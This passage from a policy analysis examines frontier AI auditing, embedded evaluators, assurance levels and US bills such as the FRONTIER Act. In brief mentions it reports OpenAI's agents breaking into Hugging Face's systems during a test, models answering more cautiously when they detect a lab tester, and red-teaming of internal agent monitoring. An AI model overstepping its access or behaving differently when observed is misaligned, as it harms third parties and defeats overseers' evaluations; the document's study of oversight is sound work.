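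These requirements would exclude the worst auditors but leave the rest under pressure to please the companies that hire them. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too, and they still invented readings for the factories that hired them. Without a new law, the task force could ask each company to have its board committee choose the auditor, and to disclose who the auditor is and how much the company pays it.

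### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work alongside their staff. Amodei proposed this on 12 September, in an essay urging companies to slow the improvement of their models. Embedded evaluators would verify that a slowdown was real. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set these terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026):

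| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's access | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

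METR's access at Anthropic is broader, which helps because an assessor may find signs of trouble outside its original scope. If a test of a model's hacking abilities suggests that someone has tampered with the training data, an assessor with employee-like access can probably investigate, while one with a narrow agreement has to ask the company for permission. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of bringing in four organisations with different skills, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Anthropic has other evaluators too, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

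Delaying a report can make it useless. If a developer releases a major model every two months, an assessment that takes six weeks and is then held for 30 days would appear 72 days after work began, when a newer model was already on sale. A regulator could allow delays only for a specific reason, such as an unfixed security flaw, and limit their length.

Redaction is harder to limit. When Amodei made the proposal, he said Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". "Proprietary" could cover almost anything about how a company trains a model. A regulator that received the full report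 could check whether the published version was misleading, but these agreements give no regulator a right to the full report.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. METR is a private organisation that works at Anthropic by invitation. However, METR can publish its reports, while those of bank examiners are normally confidential.

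Embedded assessors may also grow too close to their hosts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotation would help, as it does in financial auditing, but only if there are enough qualified people, and METR already works inside both companies.

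Some evidence suggests that close access produces useful criticism. Before the November agreements, a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the gaps they found, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Outsiders with access only to the public product would probably have missed those gaps.

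### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor needs to talk to employees as well as read documents. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing, because they "need access to people, primarily". A dispute at OpenAI shows that the rules for such conversations can be unclear.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part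 of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public statements do not settle which account is right. A researcher whose job includes talking to assessors could tell them something that company policy forbids, and a company could use a vague policy to punish a conversation it didn't like. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now say less to assessors, even about matters they are free to discuss.

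The law does not clearly protect such conversations. SB 53 covers certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, but METR is neither. A regulator could require each developer to write down what staff may tell an accredited assessor without permission, and could give those conversations the same protection as reports to the government. Before sharing sensitive material, such as security details that would help a thief, staff could be required to ask a named official, who would have to answer within a day or two. The assessor should be able to report any refusal.

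### Four levels of assurance

Access differs so much between these arrangements that the word "audit" reveals little about how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the differences visible. An auditor would state the level of each audit, so that readers could tell a brief test of one product from a deep investigation of a company. In outline, Brundage and colleagues define the levels as follows:

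| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Heavy | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information | Less | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Much less | Not yet feasible |
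| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception | Least | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of its safety decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company might show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read.

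Suppose a developer claims that it never lets a model edit its own safety monitors. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and read the company's description of its permissions. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview engineers and compare their answers with internal records. At the higher levels, the auditor would also need a way to detect whether the company had deleted or forged records, perhaps by checking them against independent measurements of its computers' activity.

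METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because its staff can look across the company rather than rely only on what managers choose to show them. Six people may be too few to cover everything at that level. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's internal certifiers was several times larger and still missed a fatal flaw. OpenAI's assessors probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, depending on the scope of each agreement. Neither arrangement reaches AAL-3, because the assessors depend on the company for most of their evidence and have no proven way to detect a determined attempt to deceive them.

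The White House accord does not specify an assurance level, so a company could apparently meet its commitment with an audit at AAL-1 or even below it. The task force could fix this by asking all six companies for AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the developers closest to the state of the art.

### Whether audit methods can keep pace

Better access does not help much if the tests are unreliable, and auditors still have no agreed standards to follow. Amodei's proposal would nevertheless give them the extra job of confirming that companies had slowed down. Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei was "extremely naive" about the work involved.

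One problem is that models can behave differently depending on who is testing them. In August, researchers at Transluce reported giving models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

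If an embedded assessor uses an employee's account, the model may treat them as an employee and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Assessors could run some tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results, although the model might still respond differently because of the style of the questions.

Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Random samples often miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Automated searches could cover far more conversations, but they mostly find the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to look for. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they occur.

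Staffing also limits the pace. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Few non-profits can hire that many experts, and developers can usually pay more. AI tools may let small teams do more of the routine testing, but an auditor that relied on the developer's own model for this would have a new conflict of interest.

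Brundage and colleagues would deal with rapid change by having auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as a particular model version and set of filters. The conclusion would lapse when any of those assumptions no longer held. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change daily, and a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Auditors would examine slower-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth at longer intervals. This is more realistic than an annual certificate, but a developer that changes its model every week could lack a valid audit for much of the year unless its auditors can repeat the important tests almost as fast as it makes the changes.

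## Three bills before Congress: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three bills before Congress would create a permanent federal regulator of frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

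### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a first draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a shorter bill with four co-sponsors, giving it three supporters from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The new bill dropped the draft's sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would also override state law on only three subjects, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

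According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which removes the most disputed part of the July bill. Transformer reports that it sets no binding federal safety standards. The details below come from the July text, the latest full version, and some may change in Trahan's final wording.

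### Three sizes of developer

The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. The count includes later training as well as the original run, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company's duties increase with its revenue and its spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months:

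| Size | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization |

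The revenue threshold is much lower than California's. But a developer has the duties of a large one only if it exceeds both amounts, so a well-funded developer that had sold nothing would still not have those duties.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense for revenue, since inflation and growth would otherwise bring in small firms, but less sense for computing power, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less of it. If a dangerous model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

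### A compliance audit and a separate test of adequacy

The yearly audit for large developers checks whether the developer substantially followed its own safety framework. It closely resembles the one in Illinois, including the developer's right to choose the auditor and restrict note-taking.

The drafting is inconsistent about whether officials would see the unredacted audit report. One clause has the developer send them a redacted copy, and another gives them access only to a redacted version. But a general rule requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should clarify that the general rule applies, so that officials can check the redactions.

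Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, or verifier, which has a harder job than the compliance auditor. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and its test consists of 50 easy questions. The auditor could correctly report that the developer kept its promise, but the verifier would have to decide whether those questions were enough. The verifier would also look at both internal use and public release of models.

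The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether it considers the response adequate. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the verifier has seven days to issue a supplementary report. These deadlines suit a product that changes every few weeks much better than a yearly certificate does.

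The bill is weaker on what happens after a verifier finds a problem. It is unclear whether a developer would break the law if it hired a verifier, cooperated fully and then declined to fix the problem. The Under Secretary must make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but the bill's penalties are for failing to hire, admit or answer a verifier, or to report truthfully. Fathom, which supports the bill, has asked for more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

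### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Subcontracting would let a firm that understands corporate governance bring in specialists on pathogens, but the licensed verifier would remain responsible for their work.

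The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan was materially misleading, or the verifier departed from it in a way that damaged its work.
- It lost its independence or failed in its other duties.
- Its methods became obsolete.
- A model it verified did not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

A verifier can defend itself against the last of these by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put weaknesses in writing and partly offsets the pressure to please the developer that chooses and pays them. It could also lead them to produce long lists of minor faults.

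The offset works only if the Under Secretary can tell when a model has fallen short, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal this. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, but does not require it. This power would resemble Gujarat's back-checks if the Under Secretary used it on a random sample of reports, with a different verifier each time.

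Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The thousands of women who sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence over PIP breast implants would have had no case under this rule. Some protection is reasonable, but the bill would protect verifiers even when they are careless. Liability up to a fixed amount, say a few times the yearly fee, would give them a reason to be careful without bankrupting them.

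### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably qualify as a loss of control.

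"Probably" is necessary because the July text does not define loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different proposal, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first, provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Suppose the developer receives one on 1 March:

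1. By 11 March it can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
2. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
4. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the current facts.

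The order must describe the risk and the conditions for lifting it. It would normally also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by renaming the model. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is much better than the letter that shut down Claude Fable 5. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still try to use export law by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, so an order that lasted 18 days, as the Fable 5 restrictions did, might never come before a judge.

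### A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster

Suppose a very large developer has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to 200 deaths, and that everyone agrees on these numbers, though in practice they never would. The bill would still leave several questions open.

The first is whether this is a "catastrophic risk". Two hundred deaths is well above the bill's threshold of more than 50, but the deaths must come from a single incident, as under the state laws. The June draft had no such condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

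The bill also covers only certain causes of harm, nearly the same ones as California's SB 53. Help with weapons counts only if it is not publicly available, so if the model helped a terrorist make a nerve agent, the developer's lawyer could argue that the same instructions were in a library. If the 200 people died because hospitals followed the model's bad advice on doses, the bill would not apply.

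As in California, the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", with no minimum probability. Weighing probability against magnitude, as the Supreme Court did in *Basic*, gives 0.2 expected deaths a year. That may look immaterial for one product, but if six developers each ran such a model for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 6%.

Next, the verifier has to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, the precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One way to compare them is to put a price on deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one at about $14 million when it assesses safety rules. At that price:

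- the risk costs 0.2 × $14 million = $2.8 million a year
- a model that brings $1 billion a year in benefits outweighs it more than 350 times over
- the benefits would still outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster were 35% a year

Hardly anyone would accept a product with a one-in-three chance of killing 200 people every year, so a verifier would need a stricter method than this. The bill neither requires nor forbids one. It also does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether a verifier may give extra weight to harm to people who never used the model.

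The bigger flaw is that the test compares the model with no model at all. A better filter that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would prevent 0.1 expected deaths, worth $1.4 million, so it would be worth buying. But the model passes the test without the filter, and a developer could reasonably claim that the law requires nothing more. Congress could fix this by also requiring any precaution whose benefit exceeds its cost.

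Finally, the Secretary would have to decide whether the risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". In everyday English, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance is not imminent. But read literally, the definition requires only that the *risk* be present, which it is from the day the model goes into use. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk, whereas under the narrower, everyday meaning officials would have to wait for signs that a disaster was close. A court would probably prefer the narrower meaning, but developers should not have to guess which one applies.

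### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reports. The FDA requires similar approval for new drugs. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a developer release a model while its verifier still had concerns, unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened.

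This affects who would suffer if officials could not agree on whether the example model's 1 in 1,000 risk was acceptable. A FRONTIER regulator would probably leave the model on sale, while a MONITOR regulator would probably keep it off the market.

An approval law needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a different proposal under which the government must test each model but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the tests are late. It concluded that such a requirement works only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. The alternative is to make developers wait until the review is finished, which would effectively ban new models if the regulator had too few staff to review them.

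The workload could be large. If six developers each release a major model every two months, the regulator will have 36 reviews a year. If each review occupies ten specialists for four weeks, the total is 1,440 weeks of work, enough for about 31 full-time staff. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had roughly that many people in May. These assumptions are illustrative, but they suggest that the regulator could not approve models promptly with the present staff and could do so if Congress paid for more.

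MONITOR's approval applies to release, so the FRONTIER bill is stronger on internal use, which both its verifiers and its emergency orders cover.

### Government evaluators and a speed limit: the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

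Transformer describes three ideas that go beyond the FRONTIER Act. The first is to place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would be there by law and answer to the government, but they would need the same safeguards against growing too close to the companies.

The second idea is to make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would have a claim against the developer. This would encourage care without requiring officials to decide in advance which precautions are best. It works for harms the developer can afford to pay for. Two hundred deaths at $14 million each come to $2.8 billion, which the largest developers could survive, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

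The third and most unusual idea would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a legal limit would apply to all of them. It would also give evaluators time to understand one model before the next arrived. However, capability growth is hard to measure. A limit based on test scores would tempt developers to train models to do badly on those tests. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but would miss progress from better methods. Neither would bind developers abroad, so American companies could lose their lead unless other governments agreed to similar limits.

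Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would apply from January 2029. A developer that releases a major model every two months would release nine in those 18 months. The EU's experience with medical devices shows why a regulator needs time to find and train evaluators. But duties such as reporting incidents and preserving records require little preparation and could begin within weeks.

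### Anthropic's draft and the Americans for Responsible Innovation framework

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic's draft would have required evaluators to register with the government but not to hold a licence. Officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

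The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had proposed almost the opposite in August, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI wants the government to do the independent checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over if a healthy market developed. Officials would need a fair and clearly defined procedure for stopping or restricting a model if its developer broke clear standards or the model posed "substantial risks to public safety".

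| Proposal | Who checks developers | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | On the Commerce Secretary's finding of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
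| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators without a licence | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| ARI's framework | The government first, approved private firms later | When a developer breaks clear standards or a model poses a substantial risk |

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because two of its models were shut down by a letter that gave few details. A court would have made Commerce produce its evidence about the jailbreak. Judges can act within a day or two in an emergency, so court review need not be slow.

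Because the government would have to prove to a court that catastrophe is imminent, officials would almost certainly fail to stop the model in the example, even if they could prove the 1 in 1,000 risk exactly. They would often fail to stop much more dangerous models too, because they can prove little about rare disasters with current tests. ARI's threshold is more useful because officials could act when a safety rule is broken, without having to predict a catastrophe. A short emergency order from the regulator, followed by a hearing before a judge within about a week, would address most of Anthropic's concern.

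### Public or private evaluators

The argument for private verifiers is largely the same as the argument for regulatory markets, which is that they can attract scarce experts and adapt quickly. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organizations that can improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke a licence if the work is poor. A developer that distrusts one verifier could also choose another.

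Those who favour public evaluators reply that competition helps little in such a small market. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five labs to assess, so a government team could be faster and more independent. That team would not depend on a developer for next year's fee. The government also holds classified knowledge about weapons and foreign spies, much of which it could not share with a private firm. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, gave federal testing a role in her own framework, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

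Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine existing audit regimes and found that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. For frontier AI, the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims all favour public auditors. The researchers therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, would do most of the tests without such access and most audits of governance and security.

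Dividing the work this way is more convincing than choosing one kind of auditor for everything. Nine cases from other industries cannot prove what will work for AI, but the division fits the 737 MAX case, where delegation failed on a safety-critical system rather than on routine work. Under the FRONTIER bill, private verifiers would do the sensitive work too, unless the Under Secretary built a team able to repeat it.

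Public evaluators are vulnerable to political pressure, as the other side rightly stresses. Officials at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer on bad terms with the White House could reasonably fear unfair results from such a body, and the public could fear leniency towards a favoured developer. Publishing the test methods and results would help with both problems, as would letting a private verifier record its disagreement with the government's findings.

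### Who decides what is safe enough

The FRONTIER bill divides this decision among several parties. Congress sets the general test that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and each verifier proposes its own way of judging whether the precautions are enough.

The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows which tests are right, and a method written into law in 2027 could be useless by 2028. Competing verifiers can try several approaches at once.

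However, two licensed verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. One might count the developer's revenue as a benefit and value a death at $14 million, while another might count only benefits to the public and give ten times as much weight to deaths in a catastrophe. Developers would soon learn to hire the verifier more likely to approve their models, which is a familiar weakness of regulatory markets.

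A regulator could make the value judgments and leave the technical methods to verifiers. It would publish how to count benefits, how much weight to give large disasters, and what probability of a given harm is too high. Verifiers would then compete to find the best way to measure whether a model meets those limits. A private company should not decide for everyone else how many expected deaths to accept, because that is a political question.

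### Federal law and stronger state laws

Developers and several of the July bill's sponsors wanted one national rule. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the bill offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Companies train one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the standard nationwide. If states required different safeguards, a developer might have to build several versions of a model.

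The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how businesses use AI, protected children and applied general laws. The boundary would have been awkward for California's proposed AB 1. The state probably could not have assigned evaluators to developers, but it might have kept the power to suspend a dangerous model, since emergency orders were not among the barred subjects.

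The July changes won over some critics but not others. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the preemption and the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI had opposed the June draft as written, but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

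Preemption is hardest to justify when the federal duties are weak or have not begun. A state law in force today protects people more than a federal audit that may start in 2029. The state laws are also so similar that a developer can often send the same incident report to several states, which makes the patchwork of state laws less serious than it sounds.

Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act both treat federal law as a minimum. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said that SAFE AI leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. Developers could still avoid duplicate paperwork if states accepted equivalent federal reports, as California's SB 53 already allows the state to do for incidents. That would save companies most of the cost while leaving states free to act when the federal government does not.

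### Trade secrets and the cost of compliance

Developers' strongest objection to intrusive audits is that everyone with access to their secrets might leak them. If a model's weights were stolen, the company could lose billions and a hostile government could gain the model. The FRONTIER bill lets developers impose security rules on verifiers, but the rules must be reasonable and narrowly designed to protect secrets. The verifier must disclose any serious limit on its access in its report. Assessment reports are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

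The public would see a redacted version with an explanation of what is missing. If a federal or participating state official thought the redactions were excessive, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them against the full text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with their embedded evaluators do not provide for a public official to review redactions. The bill does not state what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper, but the obvious remedy is to make the developer publish the passage.

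The cost looks affordable for the largest companies. A developer that barely qualified as very large would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If its auditors, verifiers and staff time cost $20 million, that would be 0.6% of its AI spending. A developer that barely qualified as large would spend about $330 million a year but might have only $17 million in revenue. A $2 million audit would also be 0.6% of its spending, but 12% of its revenue.

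Critics of regulation can fairly reply that delay costs developers more than auditors' fees do. If a release worth $100 million a month waits six weeks for a report, the developer loses $150 million. The FRONTIER bill mostly avoids this cost because developers don't have to wait for the verifier. MONITOR would delay releases more often but catch some dangers before release. FRONTIER therefore needs funding for good verifiers, while MONITOR needs funding for enough government reviewers to keep the wait short.

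### Whether the new office could do the job

All three bills would give the Commerce Department work it cannot do now. Its testing centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Stein and colleagues estimated that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States.

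The FRONTIER bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial, and to set up a secure system for reports. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the register of companies. Licensing verifiers, checking their work and preparing emergency orders would depend on annual funding from Congress. Extending the fees to cover the whole scheme would be a simple improvement.

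The bill would require very large developers to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with room for a client. It sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. Tying the requirement to a verifier being available protects developers from having to hire verifiers that do not exist, a mistake the EU made with medical devices. But an understaffed office, or a Secretary who disliked the law, could postpone the most important check indefinitely by licensing no one.

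The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or lift an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. A president who wanted a model released, or a rival's model stopped, would need to persuade only one cabinet member. The duty to tell Congress about each order within three days would make this harder to hide. To prevent neglect, Congress could set a date by which government evaluators must begin the assessments if no private verifier has a licence.

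## An industry-funded regulator on the model of FINRA

All three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss. The main alternative is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that companies in an industry fund and must obey, under the supervision of a government agency. Most proposals for an AI version start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

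### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Nearly all firms that deal with the public have to join, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

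FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, staff supervision and the treatment of customers. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major ones need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

Examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they find a violation and the firm does not settle, the case goes to a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or make it repay customers. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

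FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

### FINRA's record

Most of FINRA's cases are small. In 2018 it filed 921 disciplinary actions, imposed $61 million in fines, expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

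Industry funding also pays for frequent inspections. In 2014 the SEC examined about 10% of investment advisers, which have no SRO, while the SEC and the SROs together examined about half of all broker-dealers.

It is less clear whether these inspections keep bad brokers out. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and about half of those caught kept their jobs.

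FINRA's best-known failure was not detecting the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the board of its predecessor, NASD. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, customers believed they held about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. FINRA had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage but not the advisory business where the fraud took place, which it said it had no power to examine. Its own review found that examiners had missed chances to investigate, and it later set up a whistleblower office. The SEC also missed the fraud despite several detailed complaints, so the case does not prove that a government agency would have caught him.

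An earlier scandal is more worrying for AI because it involved competitors acting together. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 researchers found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. NASD, which was supposed to police the dealers, had not stopped them. The SEC censured NASD in 1996 and made it give the public more seats on its board.

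FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry governors hold a majority on its board again, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) from Bureaucracy Times, a little-known site. If the report is right, an AI law should itself set the balance of industry and public seats on the regulator's board.

### The electricity grid's regulator

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the power grid. Its rules were voluntary in 2003, when an Ohio utility let trees grow into its power lines, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such rules binding.

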